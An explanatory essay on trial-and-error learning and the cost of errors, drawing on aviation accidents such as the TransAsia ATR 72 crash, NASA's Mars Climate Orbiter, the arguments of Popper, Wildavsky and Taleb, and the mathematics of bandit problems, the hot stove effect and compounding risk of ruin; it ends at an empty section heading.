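# Learning from costly errors: why cheap trials are preferred and when expensive failures are unavoidable

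## Trials, errors and their costs: the basic ideas

Trial and error is a way of learning in which someone acts, sees what follows and acts differently next time. People learn to cook and to fly aircraft this way, and companies and computer programs can too. How much harm an error does depends a great deal on where it happens. A pilot who shuts down the wrong engine in a flight simulator suffers some embarrassment and loses some training time, but the same mistake just after take-off can destroy the aircraft and kill everyone aboard.

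A captain at TransAsia Airways in Taiwan failed a check flight in a simulator, partly because of how he handled an abandoned landing on one engine. The airline gave him more simulator training and he passed the next check. On 4 February 2015 he was flying an ATR 72, an airliner with two propellers, out of Taipei when a faulty control unit feathered the right propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air so that they stopped pulling. He cut the power of the left engine, the only one still driving the aircraft, and then had it shut down. The aircraft stalled, hit an overpass and fell into a river, and 43 people died. *Spurious Autofeather* (Lacagnina, 2017) recounts the case from the official investigation. His errors in the simulator and in the air were different, but the investigators judged that both fitted a weakness in handling emergencies that his training had already shown.

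### Trials, errors and failures

A trial is an action that someone takes partly to find out what it leads to. Few trials are pure experiments. A restaurant that adds a dish to its menu wants to sell it as well as learn whether people like it. Much of what people know about errors comes from ordinary work that went wrong. Aviation authorities learned from the TransAsia flight, for example, though nobody meant it as a trial.

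An error is an action, omission or belief that turns out wrong. In medicine, PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from a US government agency, covers both doing the wrong thing and failing to do the right one, when a bad outcome follows or easily could have followed. The TransAsia pilots made an error of omission when they skipped the procedure for identifying which engine had lost thrust.

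People usually identify an error afterwards, and they can blame the wrong cause. Woods and Cook give an example in *Perspectives on Human Error*. In 1796, the astronomer Maskelyne dismissed his assistant Kinnebrook because Kinnebrook's observations did not match his own. The astronomer Bessel later studied the case and found systematic factors behind the imprecise observations.

A failure is the bad outcome that may follow an error. Someone can often step in between the two. Early in the TransAsia take-off, the second pilot announced that the automatic feathering system had not armed, a sign of a fault, and the captain decided to continue. The captain later reached for the wrong power lever and had already moved it when the second pilot told him to wait and cross-check. The investigators concluded that even then the aircraft could easily have climbed clear and returned to land on one engine.

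An error is recoverable if the learner can still act, correct course and try again. It is unrecoverable if it ends the learner's chance to try again or does damage that nobody can undo. A recoverable error can become unrecoverable within a minute. Before the shutdown, pushing the lever forward again would have restored the left engine's power almost at once. Afterwards, a restart needed about 25 to 30 seconds, and the pilots began theirs 25 seconds before impact. Eight seconds before impact, the cockpit recorder captured the captain saying that he had pulled back the wrong throttle, as Chen and Jiang reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

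In *Coping with human errors through system design*, Rasmussen and Vicente argued that training and good design cannot eliminate human error, partly because some errors come from the same adaptive mechanisms by which people learn. They concluded that designers should help people recover from errors as well as avoid them.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a last defence. Safety specialists differ somewhat on what counts. The PSNet primer quotes a definition that includes only chance, but also counts early detection. The VA National Center for Patient Safety, part of the US health service for veterans, uses the term "close call" and allows for chance or timely intervention. The National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) has a broader definition that includes prevention and mitigation. The wording affects what people can learn from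 the event. Harm stopped by a defence is some evidence that the defence works, but if only luck prevented the harm, the same error could cause injury next time.

Before any error happens, a learner has to choose between exploration and exploitation. Exploration is trying options to learn about them, and exploitation is using the option that looks best so far. Someone who always orders the same meal is exploiting, while someone who works through the menu is exploring and will eat some bad dinners. March (1991), in *Exploration and exploitation*, applied these terms to organisations. He counted search, experimentation, play and discovery as exploration, and refinement, efficiency and execution as exploitation. He argued that organisations tend to get better at exploitation faster than at exploration, which helps them in the short run but can destroy them in the long run. The more a bad dinner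 costs, the less of the menu anyone can afford to try. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb drew on a similar idea about risk when they argued for cheap errors.

### Four properties of an error

When people call an error "big" or "small", they often combine at least four properties: how much it costs, who bears that cost, how much people can learn from it, and whether anyone can undo it.

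Error cost is everything lost when a trial goes wrong, including losses to people who did not choose the trial. It is separate from the cost of running the trial. In the 1990s Boeing was training pilots in simulators that cost at least $22 million each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pilot-Training Programs Taking Off*. In one session a pilot found his simulated jet upside down, rolled it upright as it plunged into a steep dive, and pulled out. A mistake would have cost next to nothing, even though the simulator was expensive.

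The people harmed by an error are often not the people who made it. The TransAsia crash seriously injured a taxi driver who was crossing the overpass. Training flights have harmed bystanders too. A pilot recalls in Air Facts Journal that airlines once sent an instructor and several students up in an empty jet to practise engine failures for real. He thought it was great training, but that airlines could not sustain the expense and risk. In March 1967 a DC-8 crashed near New Orleans airport while its crew practised an approach with simulated failures of two of the four engines. The crash killed all six people on board and thirteen people on the ground who, unlike the crew, had not agreed to the exercise. The benefits of an error can be spread just as unevenly, because what investigators learn from a crash helps later passengers but not those who were on the flight.

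How much an error teaches depends on the evidence it leaves behind, and a failure can destroy that evidence. Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014 with 239 people aboard. Euronews (2018) reported that four years later the official investigators could not determine why. They could not rule out that a third party had intervened, so it is not certain that the loss began with an error. Their chief said the matter could not be settled without the wreckage. In June 2026 Malaysia extended its contract for the search by another year, according to ABC News' *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families’ hopes alive* (2026).

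Evidence also has to reach someone who acts on it. In the TransAsia case, the simulator had provided that evidence cheaply. An instructor had written that the captain might need extra training in engine failures on take-off. The captain then took another check flight, which covered those failures, and the airline rated him satisfactory. The investigators concluded that the airline had not effectively dealt with an "evident and imminent" risk.

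Whether an error can be undone is separate from how much it costs. A bank that sends a million pounds to the wrong account may get all of it back, while a careless remark costs nothing and can't be unsaid. Whether an error can be undone also depends on who the learner is, because an error that finishes one learner can be recoverable for a larger one that survives it. The captain had no second chance, but TransAsia did, and it kept flying until November 2016. The engine manufacturer and Taiwan's aviation regulator could also still correct what they had got wrong.

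### When cost and information come apart

An error can teach a lot even when it does little damage, as in a hospital example from PSNet. A nurse brings a patient's pills to a shared room and hands them to the wrong man. He sees that they are not his, refuses them and tells the nurse. The error wastes only a minute or two, but it exposes a serious gap, because the last safeguard was the man's own alertness, and a confused patient might have swallowed the pills.

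The loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, meant to be the first weather satellite at another planet, was a costly error from which NASA learned comparatively little. Ground software reported the push from the spacecraft's thrusters in pound-force seconds, but the navigators' models treated the numbers as newton-seconds. A pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so the models understated each push by that factor. The thrusters also fired far more often than the navigators had expected, and the small errors built up over the nine-month journey. The spacecraft was supposed to pass 226 kilometres above Mars at its closest point and could survive down to about 80 kilometres, but later calculations put it at 57. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) describes the failure.

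The written specification for the software already required metric units, so the loss revealed nothing new about Mars or spaceflight. A thorough test on the ground could have found the mismatch at a tiny fraction of the cost. According to NASA's internal case study *Lost In Translation* (2009), the investigators found no evidence that anyone had run a complete end-to-end test of the software. The loss did teach NASA something, though. Engineers corrected the software for the next spacecraft, the Mars Polar Lander, which reached Mars on the right path before crashing for an unrelated reason. The investigators also listed weaknesses in staffing, training and communication, but many of the same issues contributed to the failure of NASA's DART mission in 2005, so NASA had not fully learned those lessons.

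Much the same fault that led to the TransAsia crash had far less serious consequences on other flights. In the five years before the crash, the automatic feathering system had malfunctioned on two other ATR 72s, and both landed safely. The engine manufacturer attributed the malfunctions to ageing connectors and advised airlines to have the control units inspected before 12,000 hours of service. The units on the aircraft that crashed had far fewer hours than that, which suggested to the investigators that ageing was not the whole explanation. A few days after the crash, a propeller on another TransAsia ATR 72 feathered without cause. That crew also landed safely, and the manufacturer found signal faults in the control unit similar to those from the crash, as Lacagnina notes.

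The safe landing gave much the same evidence about the component as the crash did. But only the crash showed how badly a crew could respond, and that the airline had no clear written rule for abandoning take-off when the system failed to arm. After the crash, the regulator made abandoning take-off compulsory in that situation, and the manufacturer modified the unit. We cannot know from this one case whether either would have acted as fast after another safe landing.

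### Ways to make errors cheaper

There are several familiar ways to lower the cost of an error while trying to keep what it teaches:

- Simulation moves the error into a model of the real thing, as when pilots practise engine failures on the ground.
- Small scale limits what a trial can lose, as when a chain tests a new product in one shop before stocking it in all of them.
- Reversibility keeps a way back open, such as a saved copy of a document or a contract with a break clause.
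- Isolation stops a failure from spreading, as a sealed laboratory does with a dangerous virus.
- Staged release puts a system into use in steps, with wider use or looser supervision only after each step has gone well.
- Learning from other people's errors spares the learner the trial: NASA runs a voluntary scheme in which US pilots report their own mistakes and NASA removes the identifying details, as UX Magazine's *Designing for oops* describes.

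Each method can also reduce how much people learn, as well as the cost. A flight simulator may leave out the problem that occurs in the air, and a trial in one shop may involve unusual customers. People reading about someone else's mistake may decide they would never have made it.

### Two questions and the evidence on them

Do cheap errors teach as much as costly ones, and which lessons could nobody have learned cheaply? The second question is harder to answer. After a disaster, there is nearly always some test that would have caught the problem, but it is much less clear that anyone could have known beforehand to run it.

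Several kinds of evidence bear on both questions. Mathematical theory describes what a learner loses by exploring too much or too little. In experiments, researchers can vary the penalty for an error and measure what people do next, which they can't do with real accidents. Accident investigations examine single cases in depth, while industry statistics, such as those on the long fall in airline deaths, cover many cases in far less detail.

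Aviation has the richest historical record. Artificial intelligence is the main current case, because developers let AI systems make enormous numbers of cheap errors in training and testing, then release them to the public, who are harmed by some of the errors that remain. Researchers also disagree about whether developers will always get a second try with the most advanced systems.

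## The argument for making errors cheap, and its limits

Wildavsky and Taleb were not the first to argue for cheap errors. The philosopher of science Karl Popper had made much of the case by 1945, and all three share an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can foresee everything that a new action will lead to.
2. People discover the rest by acting and seeing what goes wrong.
3. An error helps only if someone survives it who can correct it and afford another trial.
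4. A small error often teaches as much as a large one.
5. So people should prefer many trials with small, correctable errors to a few trials with ruinous ones, and to no trials at all.

The easiest claim to doubt is that people often learn as much from a small error as from a large one. These writers supported it mainly with examples, and it may be true of some kinds of error but not others.

### Why planning cannot replace trials

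Popper held that nobody can predict where a society is heading, because what people know changes what they do, and nobody can predict a discovery without already knowing it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he aimed this argument at thinkers such as Marx, who believed that laws govern history. It also counts against any reformer who works from a master plan.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper objected to "Utopian" reformers who want to rebuild a whole society at once. J. McKenzie Alexander's *We can work it out* (2024) summarizes Popper's reasons. Rebuilding would disrupt so many lives that the planners would need the power to override complaints. It would take generations, and later leaders might drop the plan. Above all, nobody has enough experience of planning on that scale to know how to do it.

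Alexander notices a gap in this last point, since people who lack the knowledge only because they lack the experience might gain both by trying. He answers that the Soviet Union tried, with enormous effort, and failed. Its planners told funeral directors how many coffins to make each year, so if the plan called for 1,000 and only 800 people died, the directors still had to make the other 200. His evidence against central planning therefore comes from an extremely costly trial.

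Wildavsky applied similar reasoning to technology. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gases. Four days later, in a letter to the magazine *American Scientist* titled *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) defended his earlier claim that taking no risk is the highest risk of all. He objected to requiring a guarantee against error before anyone tries a technology, because someone would then have to prove that no harm will occur, ruling out one imagined danger after another. The steam engine, he wrote, would never have passed that test. He also quoted the economist Herbert Simon, who accepted that learning from experience is costly but thought that trying to anticipate experience through research is also costly and often much less reliable.

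Wildavsky called the two approaches anticipation and resilience. The essay *Carrying the Fire* quotes his definition of anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind", which tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to overcome difficulties after they occur. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but argued that resilience is usually the better strategy.

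### Keeping the losses small

Errors do the least harm when people make them on paper. In a 1972 radio talk published in *All Life is Problem Solving* (1999), Popper said that "in science we get our hypotheses to die for us." He compared an amoeba with Einstein. Both face problems, try solutions and eliminate the ones that fail. But the amoeba's expectation is part of the amoeba, so a wrong one can kill it. Einstein could write a theory down, so he and others could try to refute it without anyone dying.

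His example was the neuroscientist John Eccles, who believed that nerve cells signal to each other mainly by electricity. Popper persuaded him to state the theory precisely enough for an experiment to refute it, and a few years later Eccles and his colleagues made recordings from inside nerve cells that did refute it. Eccles lost an idea he had nurtured for nearly two decades, but he could start work on the rival chemical theory at once. Researchers later found many junctions between nerve cells that do work electrically, and Eccles admitted that he had been too quick to reject the whole electrical theory.

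Most trials cannot be done only on paper. A new tax affects real people, so Popper recommended small trials in politics. His "piecemeal" reformer changes single institutions, such as health insurance or arbitration courts, and starts with the most urgent evils. If a reform fails, the rest of society is still intact. Small steps also make it easier to see what caused what. The economics website Econlib quotes a passage in which the reformer goes step by step and compares the results he expected with the results he got. Popper then warned against reforms so complex that the reformer cannot separate causes from effects.

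David Collingridge, a British historian of science, was more concerned with timing. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes the dilemma that bears his name. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to regulate it well. By the time wide use makes the harms evident, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve this, so he recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, it does little damage in the meantime, and they can soon undo it. For example, a city can find out within months that few people ride a new bus route and send the buses somewhere else, but it may wait ten years to find out the same about a metro tunnel, which it can't move.

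In *Learning Through Failure* (1992), the organisational scholar Sim Sitkin argued that companies should seek small losses on purpose, as a strategy. The Field Guide, an online collection of research summaries, lists his five conditions for an "intelligent" failure: the action was thoughtfully planned, its outcome was uncertain, its scale was modest, people responded to the failure promptly, and it happened in a field familiar enough for them to learn from it.

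The Harvard scholar Amy Edmondson later proposed a similar test, which appears on the website Corporate Rebels. She counts a failure as intelligent if it came from pursuing a goal in new territory, was guided by a hypothesis, and was as small as possible. A trial can be both in a familiar field, as Sitkin requires, and in new territory, as Edmondson does. For example, a cook who invents a sauce knows enough about sauces to tell what went wrong, but could not have looked up the answer. NASA's loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter would fail both tests, because the loss was large and the specification already contained the right units.

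### Aircraft and banks

Taleb coined the word "antifragile" for anything that benefits, on average, from variability. In his contribution to Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011), he imagined a parcel stamped "please mishandle". A robust parcel would survive rough treatment, but this one would arrive in better condition. His main examples of good and bad systems are airlines and banks, which he compared in *Antifragile* (2012) and again in *Five Rules to help you Learn to Love Volatility*, his adaptation of the book for the *Wall Street Journal*.

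Suppose a part breaks and an airliner crashes. The crash is a disaster for the people aboard, but it does not bring down any other aircraft. If investigators find the cause, the manufacturer can redesign the part, or a regulator can change the rules, for every aircraft of that type, including those of rival airlines. All of them are then a little less likely to crash in the same way.

Now suppose a bank holds loans worth £100 million and has borrowed £95 million to make them. If the loans lose 6 per cent of their value, the bank owes more than it owns and cannot repay its lenders in full. Those lenders, having lost money, become cautious and refuse to renew loans to other firms. Some of these firms were sound but needed the credit, and some fail without it. Investigators may work out what went wrong at the bank, but by then the other firms have already failed.

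In the passage of *Antifragile* that the writer Taylor Pearson quotes, Taleb says that each plane crash makes the next one less likely, while each bank crash makes the next one more likely. He calls airline errors independent or, "in effect, negatively correlated". Strictly, these differ, because crashes are independent if one does not cause another, but are negatively correlated only if people learn from each crash and act on it. Accident statistics can test that claim about airlines.

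Taleb's complaint is about debt. He points out that when technology shares collapsed in 2000, the failures did not spread through the wider economy, because the companies had raised money from shareholders rather than lenders. Small American banks also fail in most years without starting a crisis. A plane crash that kills hundreds of people can still be a "small" error in his sense, because the airline industry survives and learns from it.

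### What makes an error useful

Airlines can learn from crashes in the way Taleb describes only if several conditions hold, and any of these can be missing in other fields. One condition is that the learner can bear the largest possible loss. Taleb required the potential loss from an error to be small and the potential gain to be large. A low average loss is not enough if a single trial can be ruinous. Someone who makes 100 independent trials, each with a 1 per cent chance of ruin, has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all.

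Failures also have to be independent, and aviation meets this condition only in part. Aircraft of the same type share design faults, so one defect can threaten a whole fleet, though one fix can also protect it. Wildavsky preferred variety. He wrote in his letter that he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the energy industry. But twenty different designs have twenty sets of faults, and what engineers learn about one may not apply to the others.

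People can learn from an error only if someone notices it. Alexander recounts that Soviet planners judged factories partly by how much raw material they used, so the factories made sofas bigger and chandeliers heavier, until the chandeliers were in danger of pulling out of the ceiling. By the planners' measure, this was success. Nobody can overlook a crashed airliner, but a product that slightly raises its users' risk of heart disease may harm people for years before anyone suspects it.

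People usually also need to trace a failure to its cause, which is why the disappearance of flight MH370 taught so little. Restaurants are an exception. Taleb groups them with airlines because bad ones close and better ones survive, but nobody has to investigate why a restaurant failed. As customers stop going to bad restaurants, the trade improves much as a species evolves, even if bankrupt owners never understand why they failed. Learning this way takes many failures, so it suits restaurants far better than airliners.

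Finally, the lesson has to reach other people who could make the same error. When Edmondson asks executives how many of their organisations' failures deserve blame, they usually say 2 to 5 per cent. When she asks how many are treated as blameworthy, they say 70 to 90 per cent. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes her conclusion that many failures therefore go unreported and their lessons are lost. Both percentages are the executives' guesses.

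### What small steps miss

Alexander agrees with Popper that planners cannot rebuild a whole society, but he does not think solving one problem at a time is the only alternative. Some problems are so closely linked that solving one makes another worse. He borrows a picture that the biologist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932 to describe evolution. Every possible combination of policies is a point on a map, and the height of the ground at that point shows how well a society would do under those policies. A reformer who takes only small steps uphill will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if a much higher one is across the valley. To reach the higher hill, the reformer has to change several policies together.

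This objection is strong against the narrowest form of piecemeal reform but weaker against Popper's broader point. Alexander wants to reform linked sets of problems rather than everything, so he and Popper mostly disagree about how big a step should be. A larger step may lead to a better result, but it also exposes more people to a mistake and makes it harder to tell which change caused which result. Reformers can sometimes try all the changes together in one town first, as long as they work there roughly as they would in a country.

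### Who pays for the lesson

Taleb praises industries that benefit from the fragility of their parts, so that "nothing fails in vain". This is easier to accept when a restaurant closes than when an aircraft full of passengers crashes. His remedy is to make decision makers share the losses. He wants managers to repay their bonuses if their firms later fail, and he says the Romans made engineers sleep under the bridges they had built. Such a rule gives engineers a strong reason to be careful, but it does little for the people on a bridge that collapses anyway.

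Wildavsky answered that every choice puts someone at risk. A society that gives up nuclear power must get its energy from other sources, which have their own dangers, and if they cost more, poor people suffer most. To him, the question was who would bear which risks. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a ban is free of risk, but it does not explain why the people who live beside a reactor should bear the risk, and he offers no rule in his letter for deciding who should.

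Bans can also do less obvious harm. In one of Wildavsky's examples, summarised on the website Contemporary Thinkers, a regulator bans a very slightly toxic chemical that people have used for many years. Manufacturers may then switch to a substitute that scientists know much less about and that could be worse. Wildavsky also expected expensive safety demands to drive out small organisations. The large ones that remained would tend to respond to trouble in the same way, so an unexpected problem would be more likely to become a catastrophe. If he was right, too much caution could make an industry more like Taleb's banks. These outcomes are possible, but his examples do not show how often they occur, and a substitute may also turn out to be safer.

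### Errors that leave no second try

Trial and error doesn't work when an error is unrecoverable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in a 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He argued that people have to foresee such threats and act beforehand, even if that is expensive, because they would have no chance to learn from the disaster afterward.

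Wildavsky had conceded part of this long before. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagined a society so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. They wrote that such a society would need to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. In his letter the following year, Wildavsky proposed guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they came.

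So he and Bostrom disagreed less about the principle than about how often it applies. Wildavsky worried that regulators could forbid any new chemical by saying that an error might be catastrophic. He also thought that people often count their fears twice. A proper assessment already weighs each danger by how likely and how bad it is, so someone who finishes one and then says "Let's be conservative" is adding the same caution again. That criticism is fair only if the assessment was complete. Besides the immediate damage, an unrecoverable error prevents every later trial and whatever people would have learned from those trials. And people may not agree beforehand on which errors are unrecoverable, as the dispute over advanced AI shows.

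### When a costly failure is unavoidable

Even people who work hard to limit the damage from their errors will sometimes face a serious failure, because some faults appear only at full scale, after a long time or in real conditions. London's Millennium Bridge swayed sideways when crowds crossed it at its opening in June 2000, because people adjusted their steps to its slight movement and so pushed it further. A few walkers could not have caused this. Diseases caused by asbestos typically appear decades after people breathe it in, so a five-year trial would have missed most of the harm. Releasing something in stages can reveal problems of scale before they affect everyone, but it reveals slow harms only if the stages last long enough.

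Other faults are too rare to turn up in tests. A system that fails once in a million uses will probably pass 100,000 tests. If the chance of failure is p, the chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. So testers need about three million tests in a row without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses.

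Combinations of faults are harder still. A machine with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that might fail together, and 161,700 groups of three. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, an essay on calculating risks, discusses accidents in which rare coincidences cause well-tested and well-analysed systems to fail. The sociologist Charles Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he thought they were inevitable in complex systems where trouble in one part quickly affects others. Lodge (2009) takes up his idea and argues that different technologies call for different ways of coping.

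Sometimes people ignore a cheap warning or do too little about it, as TransAsia did with its captain's poor results in the simulator. In such cases the costly failure was unavoidable only in the sense that the organisation would not have acted on anything less. People can have understandable reasons for this. Most small problems come to nothing, and a company that stopped work for every one would get little done. Employees who expect blame may also keep quiet. After a disaster nobody can hide the problem or call it trivial, so a costly error can change what an organisation does even when it reveals nothing more than a cheap one.

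Some undertakings happen only once. Engineers can test each part of a new kind of spacecraft, but the whole craft first faces mission conditions on the mission itself. For much the same reason, Popper thought it unreasonable to expect a completely rebuilt society to work at once. Taleb recommends splitting large projects into small ones, and says that $100 million projects tend to overrun their budgets by a much higher percentage than $10 million projects. But planners can't always split a project, since a bridge, for example, can't carry traffic until it is finished. They can usually study existing bridges instead, but whoever builds the first of a kind has no earlier example to study. Wildavsky remarked that there must be a first generation for the second to learn from.

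## What the mathematics of exploration shows

Suppose a company can test a new method that has a 20 per cent chance of working. If the method works, the company gains 100 in total over the years it goes on using it. If it fails, the company loses L, the error cost, and returns to the old method. The average value of the trial is

0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × L = 20 − 0.8L

If a failure costs 5, the trial is worth +16, and the company should run it even though it will probably fail. Raising the cost of failure to 50 lowers the trial's value to −20, so the company should not run it, although the method is as good as before.

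A larger loss from failure also means that an idea must be more likely to succeed before it is worth testing. If a trial has probability p of success, gains 100 if it succeeds and loses L if it fails, it breaks even when 100p = (1 − p)L, which gives p = L / (100 + L).

| Cost of a failure | Value of the trial at a 20% chance of success | Least chance of success worth testing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +16 | about 5% |
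| 25 | 0 | 20% |
| 50 | −20 | 33% |
| 900 | −700 | 90% |
| 9,900 | −7,900 | 99% |

A company can afford to try ideas that are unlikely to work if each failure costs 5, but if each failure costs 9,900, it can only try what it is already almost sure about and will learn very little from doing so.

The difference grows if the company can try another untested method after each failure. If every method has the same 20 per cent chance, the company will fail four times on average before it succeeds. If each failure costs 5, the failures take 20 out of the gain of 100. If each costs 50, they take 200, twice the gain.

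Cheap trials often reveal less than expensive ones, so a cheap trial is a good substitute only if it exposes enough of the same faults. Suppose one method in five works, and a full trial gains a company 100 if the method works and loses 50 if it fails. The company can first run a rehearsal, which costs 5 whatever the result. Good methods always pass the rehearsal, and three-quarters of the bad ones fail it. Out of 100 methods, 20 good ones and 20 bad ones pass, so a method that passes has a 50 per cent chance of working, and a full trial of it is worth +25 on average. Since 40 per cent of methods pass, the whole plan is worth 0.4 × 25 − 5 = +5, compared with −20 for going straight to the full trial. But if the rehearsal catches only half of the bad methods, one in three of those that pass will work. The full trial then only breaks even, and the company loses the 5 it spent on the rehearsal.

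### Learning when every error is recoverable

Mathematicians often study repeated trials with a problem they call the multi-armed bandit, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A learner faces several machines, each with random payoffs around an average the learner does not know. On each turn, the learner picks one machine and sees what it pays. Choosing between headlines for a website is much the same problem. The lecture notes *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) describe the usual set-up, in which every payoff lies between 0 and 1.

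The learner's regret is the total payoff lost compared with choosing the best machine from the start. If one machine pays 0.6 on average and another pays 0.5, each turn on the worse one adds 0.1 to the regret. A learner who commits to one machine too early may choose the worse one and lose 0.1 a turn forever. A learner who picks at random on one turn in ten also loses at a steady rate, because half of those picks go to the worse machine even after it is clear which machine is better.

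Optimism under uncertainty does better than either. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as acting as if the environment were as close to the best case as past observations allow. A well-known rule of this kind, UCB1, tries every machine once and then always picks the one with the highest score. A machine's score is its average payoff so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of turns so far and n is the number of times the learner has tried that machine. Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) points out that a machine can score highly because it has paid well or because the learner knows little about it, and either is a reason to choose it.

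For example, suppose the learner has tried machine A 900 times, with an average of 0.6, and machine B 100 times, with an average of 0.5. A's bonus is 0.12 and B's is 0.37, so the learner picks B. If B's average stays at 0.5, the learner goes back to A once it has tried B about 280 times in total.

Under this rule, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of turns. The main term in the bound is 8 ln t / Δ for each inferior machine, where Δ is the gap between its average and the best one. For two machines with a gap of 0.1, this term is about 1,105 after a million turns and 1,474 after a hundred million. Choosing the worse machine every time would give a regret of 100,000 after a million turns and 10 million after a hundred million. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, under mild assumptions, no rule can make regret grow more slowly than logarithmically, as *Little Exploration is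 All You Need* (2023) recounts.

The guarantee is weaker when two machines are nearly alike, because the learner needs many turns to tell them apart. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), worst-case regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of turns. The average loss per turn still shrinks towards zero.

These results depend on the limit on payoffs. Trying every machine once does little harm when a turn can lose at most 1. The main term in the bound grows with the square of the payoff range, so if payoffs can range over 10 units instead of 1, and the gap between the averages stays the same, that term becomes 100 times as large. If there is no limit to how much one turn can lose, the bound no longer holds.

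### The hot stove effect

UCB1 keeps retrying options that have given poor rewards, in case their estimated values are too low. People, by contrast, often return to restaurants they liked and avoid the ones where they had a bad meal, which is usually sensible but leaves some of their mistakes uncorrected.

Suppose one option yields +3 or −2 with equal probability, an average of +0.5 per turn, and the alternative always yields 0. Everyone tries the risky option once. The half who lose never try it again, so they go on believing that it loses 2 per turn. The half who win keep using it, and their estimate gradually falls from +3 to about +0.5. The group's average belief ends up at −0.75. Over the next 100 turns, each person who gave up misses a gain of about 50.

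Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards would not sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March argued that the effect makes learners avoid risky and unfamiliar options even if they don't dislike risk or change. Learners who adapt more slowly or remember less reliably suffer less from it, but they also stay longer with options that really are bad.

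Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias towards underestimating an option appears whenever a bad start leads to fewer further tries, even if the learner never gives up the option completely. In his example, the true average payoff is zero and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely payoffs vary, is 1. A learner tries an option twice, then ten more times if the first two results average above zero, but only once more if they average below. The final average is too low in 58.7 per cent of cases, because later results dilute a good start more than a bad one. If the first two results average +1, ten more tries bring the expected final average down to 1/6. If they average −1, one more try raises it only to −2/3.

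Denrell also considered Bayesian learners, who rationally allow for how few results they have seen. They start with correct beliefs about how good options tend to be and update them by the laws of probability. Their estimates are right on average, but most of them still end up with a low one. Half of the options in his simulations were worse than zero, but between 53.4 and 57.7 per cent of the learners ended up believing theirs was, depending on how noisy the payoffs were. The pessimists had seen less evidence, so they were less sure, and their estimates were less extreme than the optimists'.

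Similarly, if online shoppers avoid poorly reviewed products and only buyers write reviews, the effect of an unlucky early review can last much longer than that of a lucky one.

The hot stove effect gives a second reason to prefer small errors. A learner can try an option again after a small error to check whether the result was typical. If the error was serious, avoiding the option may be the only sensible choice, but the learner will then never find out whether their low opinion of it was right. Denrell accepts that it makes no sense to keep sampling something that looks much worse than the alternatives, so stopping may be the best decision even when the learner's belief is false.

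### How small risks add up

After an unrecoverable error, the learner loses everything that would have come later. If a company's future is worth 10,000 and trying a new method has a 1 per cent chance of ending the company, that risk alone means an average loss of 100, as much as the method would earn if it worked.

The risks also compound. A learner who faces a 1 per cent risk of ruin per trial has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 trials (0.99¹⁰⁰) and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500. Cutting the risk to 0.1 per cent raises the chance of surviving 100 trials to 90 per cent, but the chance of surviving 1,000 is only 37 per cent. A tenfold cut in risk therefore allows about ten times as many trials for the same chance of survival. If the risk per trial stays constant and the trials continue indefinitely, ruin is still certain.

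The learner has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the risk per trial falls fast enough. If the first trial carries a 1 per cent risk of ruin and each later trial carries half the risk of the one before, the total chance of ruin never reaches 2 per cent. If the risk instead falls to half of 1 per cent on the second trial, a third of 1 per cent on the third and so on, ruin is still certain eventually, although the learner has about an 87 per cent chance of surviving the first million trials.

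A record without failures is weak evidence of how large the risk is. After n trials without a failure, someone can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To have the same confidence that the rate is below p, testers need about 3/p clean tests. This rule comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of n clean tests in a row, equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms. That gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

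After 100 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But a system that fails 3 per cent of the time has only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through another 100 trials. So 100 clean trials can't show with much confidence that a disaster in the next 100 is unlikely. Someone who wants to be 95 per cent confident of a 99 per cent chance of surviving the next 100 trials needs about 30,000 clean trials first. That may be practical in a simulator, but it is a serious obstacle for self-driving cars, whose trials are measured in miles driven on roads.

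The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that conditions in testing match those in use. It also works best for someone who can watch systems fail. Suppose 1,000 learners each take 100 trials, and each trial carries a 1 per cent chance of ruin. About 366 learners survive, all with perfect records, and none of them can tell from that record alone that they were lucky.

### Agents that try everything

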